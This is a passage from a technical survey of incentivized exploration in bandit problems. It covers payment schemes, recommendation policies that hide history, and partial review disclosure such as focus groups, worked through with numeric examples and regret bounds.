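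In both models, the principal must be able to see which option an agent took. But a funding agency often sees only a scientist's result, not whether it came from an ambitious project or from luck on a safe one. Han and colleagues show that a principal that can base payments only on rewards cannot get agents to take the options it wants.

### Paying the difference between past averages

In the Bayesian models, people have beliefs about options that nobody has tried. Real customers may just compare average ratings. This is how agents behave in the model of Wang and Huang, which has full disclosure and no discounting. The principal pays a fixed amount at the start to get each of the k options tried once. After that, the least it must pay to get an agent to take option i is

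compensation = highest past average − past average of option i.

Regret depends instead on the true means, so the two moved in opposite directions in the earlier example. There, twenty unlucky observations had reversed the averages of options with true means of 0.9 and 0.1. If ten of those observations came from each option, the principal could correct the mistake by splitting the next twenty agents evenly.

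With typical rewards, the two averages would then meet at 0.5. The ten agents who took the worse option would add 8 to regret. The other ten would need payments that started at 0.8 and shrank as the averages converged, for a total of about 3.5. After that, the better option would usually have the higher average, and the principal would pay mainly for tries of the worse one. Each of those tries would add to both regret and total payments.

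### Why compensation need only grow like log T

Wang and Huang show that a standard bandit algorithm keeps both totals low. The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, gives each option a score equal to its past average plus a bonus of

√(2 ln t/n),

where t is the current round and n is the number of times agents have taken that option. The principal wants the agent to take the option with the highest score, and pays compensation if it doesn't also have the highest average. Let Δᵢ be the gap between the mean of option i and that of the best option. The proof has four steps:

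1. No payment is larger than the bonus of the chosen option. That option's average plus its bonus is at least as high as every other score, and every other score is at least as high as that option's average.
2. Agents take a worse option i at most about 8 ln T/Δᵢ² times. By then its bonus is less than half the gap, so it can win only if one of the averages is off by more than its bonus. This happens at most π²/3 times on average.
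3. The bonuses over n tries of one option add up to at most √(8n ln T). With n = 8 ln T/Δᵢ², the total is 8 ln T/Δᵢ.
4. The best option may also need compensation after a run of bad luck, but not once agents have taken it more often than any other. It then has the smallest bonus, so it can have the highest score only if it also has the highest average. These payments add at most another 8 ln T/Δᵢ for each worse option.

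Total compensation is therefore at most

Σ 16 ln T/Δᵢ + 2kπ²/3,

where the sum runs over the worse options. With two options, a gap of 0.1 and a million agents, this comes to about 2,200, or 0.002 per agent.

The bound is very large when the gap is tiny, but the first and third steps also give a bound that doesn't depend on the gaps. The bonuses over all T rounds total at most √(8kT ln T), so compensation never grows faster than about √T, the same rate as worst-case regret.

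No method with comparably low regret can pay much less. A 1985 theorem by Lai and Robbins covers algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T. Such an algorithm must take each worse option at least about ln T/KLᵢ times, where KLᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish that option's rewards from the best option's. If each of these tries costs about Δᵢ in compensation, the total is of order

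Σ Δᵢ ln T/KLᵢ.

The difficulty is that the principal could wait until the best option looks bad by chance, and explore cheaply then. Wang and Huang rule this out for examples in which rewards are 0 or 1, the best option has a mean of at least 0.9 and the others have means of at most 0.2. However the principal chooses when to explore, the best option's past average at those times is at least half its true mean in expectation, apart from an error that vanishes as T grows. An average of 0.45 is still at least 0.25 above the other options' means, and the principal has to make up that gap. An anonymous reviewer supplied a simpler argument for algorithms that don't know T in advance. The averages eventually settle close to the true means, and after that there are no more chances to explore cheaply.

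The upper and lower bounds agree only in their order of growth. With means of 0.9 and 0.1 and a million agents, the Lai and Robbins theorem requires about eight tries of the worse option. Paying the full gap of 0.8 for each try would cost about 6, while the upper bound for UCB is about 290.

Wang and Huang also analyse two other rules and test all three in simulations with nine options and 10,000 agents. A version of Thompson sampling did best on both total compensation and total regret. Thompson sampling draws a plausible mean for each option at random and picks the option with the highest draw. Their version does this for every other agent, and the rest take the option with the highest average. The other rule explores at random, with a probability that falls over time. Lowering its exploration rate reduced compensation but increased regret.

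### When payment changes the rating

A discount may influence the review as well as the purchase. If customers who get a coupon rate a camera more generously, later customers see an inflated average and might keep buying a mediocre camera after the discounts end.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) raise this objection to the earlier models in *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift*. They cite customer satisfaction research, including work by Martensen, Grønholdt and Kristensen across several Danish industries, as evidence that people tend to give higher ratings when they have had a discount.

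In their model, a payment of x raises the reported reward by at most ℓx, for some constant ℓ. Nobody can separate the true reward from this inflation, so both the principal and the agents rely on the inflated averages. The principal uses the same UCB rule as before and doesn't need to know ℓ.

The method survives because payments shrink as an option becomes better known. Each payment is still at most the bonus, so after n tries the inflation in an option's average is at most 2ℓ√(2 ln t/n). This shrinks at the same rate as the bonus itself. If ℓ is 0.5, for example, an option with 10,000 tries among a million agents has an average that is too high by at most about 0.05. The inflation acts like a larger bonus on the worse options, and the regret bound becomes

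Σ 8(1 + ℓ)² ln T/Δᵢ + a constant.

With ℓ = 0.5, the main term is 2.25 times as large as without inflation. The compensation bound grows in proportion to 1 + ℓ. Liu and colleagues also prove bounds of order log T for random exploration and for Thompson sampling.

This answers the objection only if small payments cause small distortions. Suppose instead that any coupon, however small, adds 0.2 to a rating. A camera with a true mean of 0.5 would average 0.7 among customers with coupons, while the best camera has a true mean of 0.6. Whenever the worse camera's average fell behind, a few small coupons could raise it again, so the camera could keep attracting customers indefinitely. The shop knows which reviews followed a coupon, but if it ignored them, it would lose the information it had paid for.

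### Too many options to try one by one

The bounds above grow with the number of options, so they are of little use to a shop with millions of products. In *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits*, Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2025) treat the options as points in a continuous space, where similar products lie close together. They assume the mean rewards of two options differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them. Payments can inflate ratings in the same way as in Liu and colleagues' model.

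Their principal places a grid over the space and applies UCB to the grid points. If the points are a distance ψ apart, the best grid point may be worse than the best option by about Lψ, which adds up to LψT over all agents. In d dimensions there are about 1/ψᵈ grid points, and learning which is best adds about √(T/ψᵈ). A finer grid reduces the first loss but increases the second. The two balance when ψ is about T^(−1/(d+2)), and regret is then of order

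T^((d+1)/(d+2)),

ignoring logarithms. Compensation has the same rate, because the limit of √(8kT ln T) also depends on the number of grid points. Without constants, both bounds come to the following for a million agents:

| Dimensions | Order of regret and of compensation | With a million agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 2 | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |
| 3 | T^(4/5) | 63,000 |

If rewards also depend on the customer, the dimensions that describe customers count too. For example, one relevant product feature and two relevant customer features would give a rate of T^(4/5).

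In simulations with 20,000 agents and one dimension, a grid of 17 points gave regret of 223 and compensation of 45. With only 3 points, regret rose to 2,774 and compensation hardly changed. A grid of 100,000 points, five for every agent, gave regret of 6,663 and compensation of 3,822. With the best grids, regret was lower in two dimensions (184) than in one, then rose to 659 in three, although the researchers write that regret and compensation both increase with the number of dimensions.

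No algorithm has a better worst-case rate for regret, even if it can choose for everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues don't prove a matching lower bound for compensation. In ordinary bandit problems, an algorithm can often lower its regret by refining its grid only around the most promising options. The paper leaves open whether this would also lower regret when the principal has to pay, and whether compensation would stay low.

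### Letting different tastes do the exploring

In the models so far, all agents agree on which option is best. *Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users* (Chen, Frazier and Kempe, 2018) studies agents with different tastes. Each option has several attributes, such as a camera's weight and picture quality, and agents differ in how much they care about each one. The principal knows the distribution of tastes but not the next agent's tastes.

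People who like light cameras will keep buying them without a discount, and everyone else can learn about the picture quality from their reviews. The principal therefore pays agents to try an option only when few people have tried it and the next agent is unlikely to choose it without payment.

If every option is the favourite of at least a share s of agents, total payments stay below a limit of order k²e^(2/s), however many agents arrive. Regret is of order ke^(2/s) + k log³ T. If agents have only a limited number of distinct tastes, regret also stays below a fixed limit, whereas the regret of a bandit algorithm choosing for identical agents must grow as log T.

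The exponential term, e^(2/s), is about 55 if each option is the favourite of half the agents, but about 485 million if the share is a tenth. Chen, Frazier and Kempe replace it with a polynomial in k and 1/s when the principal knows s or the number of distinct tastes is limited. The assumption also excludes any camera that is nobody's favourite, which would have no enthusiasts whose reviews could reveal its faults.

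## Recommending an option while hiding the history, 2014 to 2025

A principal that keeps past results to itself can sometimes get people to explore without paying them, by giving each person only a recommendation. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, give the example of Waze, a navigation app that learns how fast a road is from the drivers on it. Its president admitted that Waze sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about it. If Waze did this too often, drivers would stop following its directions. Kremer and colleagues work out how much exploration a principal can recommend while people still follow its recommendations.

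### When a recommendation is worth following

The main model has two options, each with a fixed but unknown reward, so a single try reveals it. Agents know how likely each possible reward is, their place in line, and the principal's recommendation rule. They don't see what earlier agents chose or received.

An incentive-compatible recommendation is one that an agent does best to follow given this knowledge. For a recommendation of option i, this means that

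E[reward of i − reward of j | the principal recommends i] ≥ 0

for every other option j. The inequality is about averages, so an agent who follows the advice may still lose by it in a particular case.

The principal recommends the option that looked worse at the start either because an earlier agent tried it and it proved better, or because nobody has tried it and the principal wants to find out how good it is. The agent can't tell which, so they should follow the advice if the probability of the first case times its average gain is at least as large as the probability of the second times its average loss.

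Sending a more detailed message, such as a star rating, would not help the principal. The agent would use the rating to work out which option is best, and the principal can do the same calculation and send only the answer. If option 2 is the best choice after a three-star rating and also after a five-star rating, it is still the best choice for an agent who knows only that the rating was one of the two. Economists call this the revelation principle. It can fail when agents know something the principal does not.

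### Three agents are enough

In the running example, option 1's reward r is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and option 2 pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Under full disclosure, nobody ever tries option 2 if r is above 0.4. A principal that hides r can make sure that somebody tries it within three agents:

1. Agent 1 takes option 1, which has the higher expected reward, and the principal sees r.
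2. The principal recommends option 2 to agent 2 if r is at most 0.8, and option 1 otherwise. An agent who hears "option 2" knows only that r is between 0 and 0.8. Option 1 is then worth 0.4 on average, the same as option 2, so the agent loses nothing on average by following the advice.
3. The principal recommends option 2 to agent 3 if agent 2 tried it and it paid 1, or if r is above 0.8 and option 2 is still untried. The first case has probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and an average gain of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which contributes 0.192. The second has probability 0.2 and an average loss of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which contributes 0.1. The gain is larger, so agent 3 follows the advice.
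4. The principal now knows both rewards and recommends the better option to everyone else.

With a cutoff of 0.8, agent 2 is indifferent and might not follow the advice. Chakarov and colleagues therefore use 0.799, which gives agent 2 an average gain of 0.0005.

The average rewards under the three arrangements are as follows:

| | Full disclosure | Recommendations | A planner who gives orders |
|---|---|---|---|
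| Agent 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Agent 3 | 0.628 | 0.592 | 0.7 |
| Each later agent | 0.628 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total regret for a million agents | 72,000 | 0.508 | 0.5 |

The recommendations do almost as well as orders. The difference of 0.008 comes from cases where r is above 0.8 and the principal has to delay exploring by one agent.

The exploration leaves agents 2 and 3 worse off than they would be under full disclosure, but they do at least as well as they would with no information. Sellke (2023) points out in *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* that this lower bound holds for every incentive-compatible policy.

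### How many agents have to explore

Kremer and colleagues prove that the best policy for two options always gives each agent a cutoff. The cutoffs rise from one agent to the next, and an agent explores if r lies between the previous cutoff and their own. The principal starts with low values of r because an agent gives up less by leaving option 1 when r is low. Exploring these values first also makes later recommendations more credible, since the principal is then more likely to know both rewards.

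Only a limited number of agents explore, however many arrive. The explorers after agent 2 together bear an expected loss equal to the difference between the two options' prior means, which is 0.1 in the example. Each of them can accept a loss at least as large as agent 3's expected gain, which is 0.192. The number of explorers after agent 2 is therefore at most 0.1/0.192, rounded up, or one. (Kremer and colleagues print this ratio as a limit on the last explorer's place in line, which would put that place at 0.52.)

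In an example from Kremer and colleagues, exploration takes longer than they calculate. Option 1 pays between −1 and 5 and option 2 between −5 and 5, with every amount equally likely. Agent 2 explores if option 1 paid at most 1. They put agent 3's cutoff at 3.23 and say that agent 4 can cover the remaining values. But they weight agent 3's gain by the chance that agent 2 explored, when they should use the chance that agent 2 explored and found option 2 better. With the right weight, the cutoff is 2.46, and exploration continues until agent 6.

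When few agents remain, the principal should sometimes not explore at all. In the running example with ten agents, it should not send agent 3 to an untried option 2 if r is above about 0.84, because the seven later agents would gain too little.

The principal can explore sooner if agents are unsure of their place in line. Suppose agents 2 and 3 can't tell which of them came first. The principal can then always send agent 2 to option 2, as the planner does. Someone who hears "option 2" may be agent 2, who loses 0.1 on average, but may equally be agent 3, who gains 0.2 on average, so following the recommendation is worthwhile on average. Kremer and colleagues suggest that drivers, for example, may know only whether they are travelling before, during or after rush hour. However, agents now have a reason to find out their exact place.

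This works only if option 1 might give a lower reward than option 2's average. If r were always above 0.5, every agent would know that nobody before them had a reason to try option 2, and no recommendation could persuade them to try it.

Kremer and colleagues also extend the policy to noisy rewards by giving the same recommendation to a whole block of agents and using the block's average reward. Each block has T^(2/3) ln T agents, and total regret is also of order T^(2/3) ln T. With a million agents, each block has about 138,000 agents, so only seven full blocks fit.

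### Recommending a film that nobody would watch

Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, independently developed a similar model in which users decide whether to try one new product, such as a film. If the film is good, the platform may receive news that proves it, and such news is more likely when more people are watching. No such news arrives about a bad film.

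In a simple two-day version, suppose a good film is worth 1 to a viewer, a bad film is worth nothing, and the viewer values the time spent watching at 0.5. The film is good with probability 0.4, so nobody would watch it without advice. If the film is good, the platform's own research reveals this with probability 0.25, so the overall probability that the platform learns the film is good is 0.1.

If the platform has good news about the film, it recommends the film to everyone. If it has no news, it can recommend the film to a random third of the first day's users, which Che and Hörner call "spam". A user then gets a recommendation with probability 0.1 + 0.9/3 = 0.4, and the film is both recommended and good with probability 0.2. A recommended film is therefore good half the time, just enough to make it worth watching. If the platform recommended the film to everyone regardless of the news,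 nobody would watch, because the recommendation would be uninformative.

With these numbers, the spam is worthwhile overall only if later users outnumber first-day users. First-day viewers break even on average, but the platform may be recommending a bad film to people who would otherwise have skipped it.

In the full model, users arrive continuously. The platform starts with very little spam, because users know that hardly anyone has seen a new film. As more people watch, good news becomes more likely, so recommendations become more credible and the platform can send more spam. If there is still no news after a while, the platform concludes that the film is probably bad and stops sending spam. The process needs something to start it, such as the platform's own research or fans who would watch anyway. Without either, every early recommendation would be spam, and users would ignore it.

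### Hiding exploration among better-informed advice

*Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) studies noisy rewards and any fixed number of options. Its main technique is hidden exploration. With a small probability, the principal recommends the option it wants to learn about, and otherwise it recommends the option that looks best given the data so far. The agent sees the same kind of recommendation either way.

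Slivkins explains the condition on p with a quantity called the posterior gap, G. This is how much better option 2 looks than option 1, given the principal's data. An agent who hears "option 2" should follow the advice if

(1 − p) × E[max(G, 0)] ≥ p × (prior mean of option 1 − prior mean of option 2).

The left side is the gain from informed recommendations of option 2, and the right side is the loss from exploration. In the running example, after agent 1, E[max(G, 0)] is 0.08 and the prior means differ by 0.1, so p can be as high as 4/9. Agent 2 then tries option 2 about 67% of the time, compared with 80% under the cutoff policy. Random exploration is less efficient because it sometimes sends agent 2 to option 2 even when r is very high.

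The condition on the prior is that E[max(G, 0)] is above zero for some amount of data, which means that enough bad results from option 1 can make option 2 look better.

Mansour and colleagues use this technique to turn any bandit algorithm into an incentive-compatible one. In each group of L agents, one chosen at random gets the algorithm's recommendation, and the others are recommended the option that looks best. If L is large enough, nobody has a reason to ignore the advice.

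The cost is that the algorithm learns from only one agent in L. The other agents do at least as well on average as the one who follows the algorithm, so total regret is at most L times the algorithm's regret over T/L agents. For an algorithm with regret of order √T, this gives

L × √(T/L) = √(LT).

Regret still grows as √T, but the constant can be very large. With a million agents and L = 10,000, regret is on the order of 100,000 instead of 1,000. The required L depends on the prior, and Mansour and colleagues conjectured that some dependence of this kind was unavoidable.

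### Thompson sampling after enough initial samples

*The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (Sellke and Slivkins, 2020) shows that once the principal has enough data, it can stop hiding its exploration in this way and switch to Thompson sampling, which recommends each option with its current probability of being the best.

Let A be the smallest value of E[max(μᵢ − μⱼ, 0)] over all pairs of options, where μᵢ is the mean reward of option i. It measures how much an agent could expect to gain if they could switch from j to i exactly when i was better. Let δ be the smallest prior probability that any given option is the best. Thompson sampling is incentive-compatible once the principal has

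N = C × ln(1/δ)/A²

samples of every option, where C is a constant that Sellke and Slivkins don't calculate. In the running example, A is 0.2 and δ is 0.4, so N is about 23 times C.

The proof compares Thompson sampling with a principal that knows the true means. If such a principal recommends option i, i is the best option, and an agent who follows the advice gains at least A on average compared with any other option. With N samples of each option, the estimates used by Thompson sampling are off by about 1/√N. The logarithm accounts for the errors that may be larger in the rare cases where an unlikely option is the best. Once N is large enough, the errors are too small to cancel the gain.

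The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The prior treats the options' means as independent, so results from one option reveal nothing about another.
- The principal and all agents share this prior, and agents reason correctly from it.
- The principal commits to an algorithm that the agents know.
- The principal collects the samples with an incentive-compatible algorithm, and is certain to have them by a time fixed in advance.

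The last assumption prevents the timing of the switch from revealing information. Suppose the principal switches as soon as it has enough samples. If option 2 is good, the initial algorithm explores it for a long time and then doesn't recommend it during a later period. An agent who hears "option 2" in that period would know that the switch had already happened, and could conclude that option 2 is bad.

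If all options have the same prior mean, no agent starts out preferring one of them, so Thompson sampling is incentive-compatible from the first agent on and needs no initial samples.

Regret is then at most the length of the initial phase plus the regret of Thompson sampling, which is of order √(kT) for k options. This is a big improvement when T is large, because incentives add a fixed amount of regret instead of a multiple of √T.

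### How long the initial phase takes

To collect the samples, Sellke and Slivkins make the probability of exploration grow exponentially. Suppose the principal has already explored option 2 with probability q, in a way that doesn't depend on how good it is. If it has explored, it can give informed recommendations, which make following the advice "option 2" worth an average of λ to each agent. The overall gain is therefore qλ. This can offset the loss from new exploration with probability qλ, since rewards lie between 0 and 1 and nobody can lose more than 1. The probability of having explored then rises from q to q(1 + λ). If λ is 0.1, it takes about 145 such steps to raise that probability from one in a million to 1.

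But λ can be tiny when people have strong beliefs. A short calculation gives a lower limit on the number of agents, T, needed to make sure that somebody tries option 2. Agents who hear "option 2" must gain on average, or they would not follow the advice. The principal can do no better than to recommend option 2 to all T agents when it is better and to a single agent when it is worse. Therefore

T × E[max(μ₂ − μ₁, 0)] ≥ E[max(μ₁ − μ₂, 0)].

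Suppose beliefs about the two means follow bell curves centred on 0.6 and 0.4:

| Standard deviation of each belief | Number of yes-or-no reviews that would justify it | Minimum number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 20 | 41 |
| 0.05 | About 90 | 4,100 |
| 0.025 | About 380 | 4.4 billion |

The number of agents needed grows exponentially with the strength of people's prior beliefs, measured by how many reviews those beliefs are equivalent to. This confirms the conjecture of Mansour and colleagues that dependence on the prior is unavoidable. It also limits what recommendations can do when people already think they know which of two well-known restaurants is better.

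The problem is less severe if only one option is well known. Sellke and Slivkins prove that with two options, the exponential growth depends only on the weaker of the two beliefs. A new restaurant can therefore compete with an established one, as long as people are unsure about the new one.

The number of options, k, usually matters less. If every option could turn out better than the highest prior mean, the number of rounds needed to get people to try them all grows only in proportion to k. It can grow exponentially in k if one option's best possible mean is below another's prior mean. For example, suppose one restaurant's quality can never exceed 0.5, and many others each have an expected quality of 0.6. People will try that restaurant only if they have reason to think that all the others are unusually bad.

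These results count the rounds in the initial phase, but the regret during that phase may be lower than the number of rounds suggests. Sellke and Slivkins leave open whether a different algorithm could avoid the exponential growth in regret.

### Options that share features

Restaurants often have features in common, such as price or cuisine, so a meal at one gives information about others. In a linear model, each option has d features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for everyone, so the principal has to learn d weights instead of a separate mean for every option.

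Sellke proves that Thompson sampling is also incentive-compatible in this model after roughly d⁴/s² samples, where s is the smallest distance between any two options. With d = 10 features and s = 0.5, this is about 40,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The samples must be spread out enough to reveal every weight. The theorem also assumes that the weights are equally likely to be anywhere in a convex region around zero that isn't too narrow in any direction.

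Thompson sampling is less stable here than with independent options. In Sellke's example with three options that all start with an expected reward of zero, Thompson sampling is incentive-compatible for agent 1 but not for agent 2. Option 1 has features (1, 0) and option 3 has features (1.8, 0.6). If the principal has learned that the first weight is positive, option 3 has the higher expected reward. But Thompson sampling still sometimes recommends option 1, because option 1 would be better if the second weight were very negative. An agent who is told to take option 1 should therefore take option 3 instead.

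Collecting the initial samples can also take a number of rounds exponential in d. In Sellke's example, only two options reveal the last weight, and both have small rewards. They look attractive only if the other d − 1 weights add up to much less than expected, which becomes exponentially less likely as d grows.

Schiffer and Sellke (2025), in *Geometry Meets Incentives*, show that this problem disappears if the options fill a ball, because a ball has no corners. In Sellke's earlier example, the option that looks best is a corner of the set, and it still looks best after a small change in beliefs. On a ball, even a small change in beliefs moves the best-looking option, so the principal can use a little information about an unexplored direction to get agents to move a little way in that direction. Their choices reveal more about it, and the next recommendation can go at least twice as far.

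The first move may be extremely small. For one class of priors with 10 features, the paper's bound on a quantity that determines the move's size is about one in 60 million. But growing by a factor of 60 million takes only about 26 doublings.

The number of initial samples is polynomial in d, but Schiffer and Sellke don't specify the power, so their theorem gives no usable figure for 10 features. The theorem requires that the weights vary in every direction and have some chance of pointing in any direction, and that very large values are not too common. The two results also don't fit together exactly, because Sellke's theorem needs a minimum distance between options and a ball contains options that are arbitrarily close together. When the principal switches to Thompson sampling on a ball, its recommendations are therefore only approximately incentive-compatible, and an agent may gain slightly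 by ignoring them.

### Would people follow the advice?

All these guarantees assume that agents know the principal's policy and believe the principal will stick to it. Sellke describes the agent as someone who knows the algorithm's source code. Few diners would read a recommendation system's code, and even fewer could work out what a recommendation implies about their expected reward.

Even a well-meaning principal has a reason to depart from the policy. Suppose r is 0.9 in the running example. Under the policy, the principal recommends option 1 to agent 2 and leaves the exploration to agent 3, for a combined expected reward of 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. If the principal sends agent 2 to option 2 instead, the two agents expect 0.4 + 0.94 = 1.34, and nobody else is affected. But if agent 2 suspects that the principal would do this for every r, they learn nothing from the recommendation and do better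 with option 1. Agent 2 can't check whether the principal is following the policy, because the principal has to hide the history that would prove it.

An outside auditor could inspect the code and the records without showing them to agents. This would help agents trust the principal, but they would still have to believe that the policy was in their interest.

People may also follow recommendations out of habit, without this reasoning. Such users, whom Che and Hörner include in an extension of their model, make exploration easier. But a platform could send them to bad options more often than an incentive-compatible policy would allow, so they would no longer be guaranteed to do at least as well as with no information.

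Hiding results is hardest to defend when the stakes are high. Kremer and colleagues mention an Israeli court order that made the government publish the results of child liver transplants in public hospitals. The differences in results were far from statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly chose to go abroad, and the operations virtually stopped in Israel. In their model, this is full disclosure ending exploration too early. But parents were deciding about their own child's operation, and the average benefit to later patients is a weak reason to withhold the results from them.

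Immorlica and colleagues propose that the principal show each agent some of the actual results instead of a recommendation. Agents then need to trust the principal less, because they can compare the options directly without working out why the principal would recommend one.

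## Showing each person a fixed part of the history: the two-level design

A platform that wants to show people real reviews instead of a recommendation still can't show every review to everyone. Slivkins proves that when agents share the same prior beliefs and see the full history, the probability that nobody ever tries the option that looked worse at the start is at least the difference between the two options' prior means. In the two-option running example, this difference is 0.1, and the actual probability is 0.6.

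The proof tracks option 1's lead over option 2 in people's beliefs. The lead starts at 0.1, and new evidence doesn't change it on average. People try option 2 only when the lead has fallen to zero or below, so those cases add nothing positive to the average. The cases in which nobody tries option 2 must therefore contribute at least 0.1, and since the lead can't exceed 1, their probability is at least 0.1.

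So each person should see only some of the reviews. Immorlica and colleagues choose them by two rules:

- The platform decides whose results each agent will see before anyone arrives.
- Whoever sees an agent's result also sees everything that agent saw. This property is called transitivity.

A subhistory is the part of the history that an agent sees. The platform can publish its whole plan in advance as a list of which earlier agents' records each agent will see. It still has to keep to the plan, but an outsider can check such a list more easily than the code of a recommendation system.

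### Why agents can take the reviews at face value

Somebody's choice of restaurant can reveal information that isn't in their review. Suppose agent 1 eats at restaurant A. Agent 2 reads agent 1's review and goes to restaurant B, but would have gone to A if the review had been good. If agent 3 sees only agent 2's review of B, they can work out that agent 1 had a bad meal at A. If agent 3 initially thought A's quality was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, this lowers its expected quality from 1/2 to 1/3, even though they haven't read any reviews of A.

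If agent 3 sees both reviews, agent 2's choice tells them nothing more, because agent 3 already knows everything that agent 2 knew. The same is true of any transitive plan. Let S be the set of earlier agents whose results agent t sees. For given mean rewards, the probability of those results is the product, over all agents s in S, of

Pr(s chooses option aₛ, given what s saw) × Pr(reward rₛ from option aₛ).

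What s saw is part of what t sees, so the first factor doesn't depend on the mean rewards and cancels when agent t applies Bayes' rule. Agent t can therefore treat the choices as fixed in advance and only the rewards as random. Agent t doesn't need to know how earlier agents reasoned, what those agents believed at the start, or what happened to anyone outside S. The argument requires that nobody has private information, such as a tip from a friend, because a choice could then reveal it.

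The cancellation fails if the platform reads the reviews before choosing which to show. A restaurant with five good and five bad reviews would look perfect if the platform showed only the good ones. A diner who knew this would have to guess what was missing. In economic models where a seller can choose which facts to reveal, buyers often assume that withheld facts are bad, so the seller ends up revealing everything. This is called unraveling. Immorlica and colleagues avoid it because their platform chooses which reviews to show before any are written.

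Fixing the disclosure schedule in advance can also help a platform that is free to react to results. *Balanced Social Learning* (Koh and Li, 2025) studies people with different tastes who choose between two products, each either good or bad. In the paper's policy, the platform discloses nothing for a set period and then publishes everything. Suppose product 1 is good with probability 0.4 and product 2 with probability 0.2, and a good product is worth 1. Each person's taste adds a random amount between 0 and 0.5 to the value of each product. Before the platform publishes anything, 18% of people choose product 2, so the platform learns about both products.

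The length of the silence must not depend on the results. If the platform ended it as soon as product 1 did well, every further day of silence would be bad news about product 1, and people might abandon a product before the platform had learned enough about it. By making the fixed silence long enough, the platform can bring the probability that people eventually choose well as close to 1 as it likes. But Koh and Li count only long-run losses, so losses during the silence don't matter in their model. Their policy also needs some people to prefer each product from the start. The design of Immorlica and colleagues works even if everyone has the same tastes, because it relies on chance to produce exploration.

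### What agents do with the reviews they see

In the model of Immorlica and colleagues, every reward is either 1 or 0, like a good or a bad meal. The mean reward of each option is unknown but lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Each agent forms an estimate for every option and takes the option with the highest one. If the agent has seen N results for an option, the estimate must meet these conditions:

- If N is at least some threshold n₀, the estimate is within 1/(16√N) of the observed average.
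- If N is zero, the estimate is at least 1/3.
- If N is between zero and n₀, the estimate can be anything.

The threshold n₀ represents the strength of people's initial beliefs, since agents can ignore the evidence until they have seen n₀ results. (The paper writes it as N_est.)

Agents may be optimistic about Chinese restaurants and pessimistic about Italian ones, or more hopeful about everything on a sunny day. They don't need to apply Bayes' rule or know the platform's plan in detail. Slivkins notes that the usual assumptions about recommendations exclude people who reason only approximately, who dislike being singled out to explore, or who won't follow advice without seeing evidence.

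However, agents have much less freedom than this suggests once they have seen n₀ results. After 100 reviews with an average of 0.6, an agent's estimate must be within 0.00625 of that average. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.096 in each direction, or 15 times as far. The two-level design would also work with a range that wide, because its proof only requires the range to shrink like 1/√N. Designs with more levels need the constant multiplying 1/√N to be small.

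Bayesian agents can fit the model too, but sometimes only with a large n₀. An agent who initially considers every quality between 0 and 1 equally likely will estimate the quality as (good reviews + 1)/(N + 2). This estimate is certain to be within 1/(16√N) of the average only once N reaches 252.

### How bad luck makes a group explore

Suppose restaurant A pleases 60% of diners and restaurant B pleases 65%. Diners choose the restaurant with the higher average rating, treat a restaurant without reviews as if its average were 0.5, and choose A in a tie. If everyone sees every review, the first diner goes to A, and somebody tries B only if A's bad reviews outnumber its good ones at some point. This happens with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, so with probability 1/3 nobody ever tries B.

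Now suppose the platform splits the first 80 diners into 20 groups of four, and each diner sees only the reviews of earlier members of their own group. Immorlica and colleagues call such a chain a focus group. Its members try B in two cases:

- The first meal at A is bad, which has probability 0.4.
- The first meal is good but the next two are bad, which has probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096.

Each group therefore tries B with probability 0.496, and the chance that all 20 groups miss it is 0.504²⁰, or about one in a million. If the same 80 diners formed a single line, the chance of missing B would be about a third. Every diner still goes wherever looks best to them. Some groups try B because they happen to get bad results from A, and those results don't have to outweigh the good ones other groups get.

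Immorlica and colleagues prove that groups also explore under the weaker assumptions of their model. With two options, n₀ + 1 members are enough. No option has a mean above 2/3, so every member gets a reward of 0 with probability at least (1/3)^(n₀+1). If that happens and the first n₀ members all took the same option, its average is 0 and the last member estimates its mean to be at most 1/16. That member estimates the untried option's mean to be at least 1/3, so they switch. With k options, the same argument works for groups of (k − 1)n₀ + 1 members.

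For n₀ = 252, the probability in this proof is about 1 in 10¹²⁰. But the Bayesian agents who need this n₀ would switch after one bad meal, which lowers their estimate from 1/2 to 1/3. Their groups explore with probability at least 1/3.

Focus groups need rewards that vary from one try to the next. In the running example, if option 1 always gives the same reward and that reward is above 0.4, the first member of every group finds this out, and no group tries option 2, however many groups there are.

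### The two-level policy and its regret

The first level of the policy consists of M focus groups with L members each. Everyone else is in the second level and sees all earlier results, including those of other second-level agents. The platform chooses M. Adding groups gives later agents better information, but the members of those groups choose with very little information.

Let p be the smallest probability with which a group tries any given option. The proof bounds the regret as follows:

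1. The groups don't influence each other, so with high probability they produce at least pM/2 results for every option.
2. With high probability, the average of n results is within √(2 log T/n) of the true mean. The agents' own deviations from the average add at most 1/(16√n). Every second-level estimate is therefore within 3√(log T/(pM)) of the truth.
3. An agent who takes the option with the highest estimate loses at most twice this error.

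The ML group members lose at most 1 each, so total regret is at most about

ML + 6T√(log T/(pM)).

The first term grows with M and the second shrinks. Ignoring L, p and other constants, they are equal when M = T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3), and regret is then also of order T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3).

With a million agents, M is about 24,000. If each group has four members, the groups contain just under 10% of the agents, and the rest see the full history. In the restaurant example, each group averages about three visits to A and one to B, so the second level starts with roughly 71,600 reviews of A and 24,400 of B. The standard error of the difference between their averages is below 0.004, while the true difference is 0.05, so practically everyone in the second level goes to B. Total regret is about 71,600 × 0.05 = 3,600. Under full disclosure, it would be at least 1/3 × 0.05 × 1,000,000, or about 16,700.

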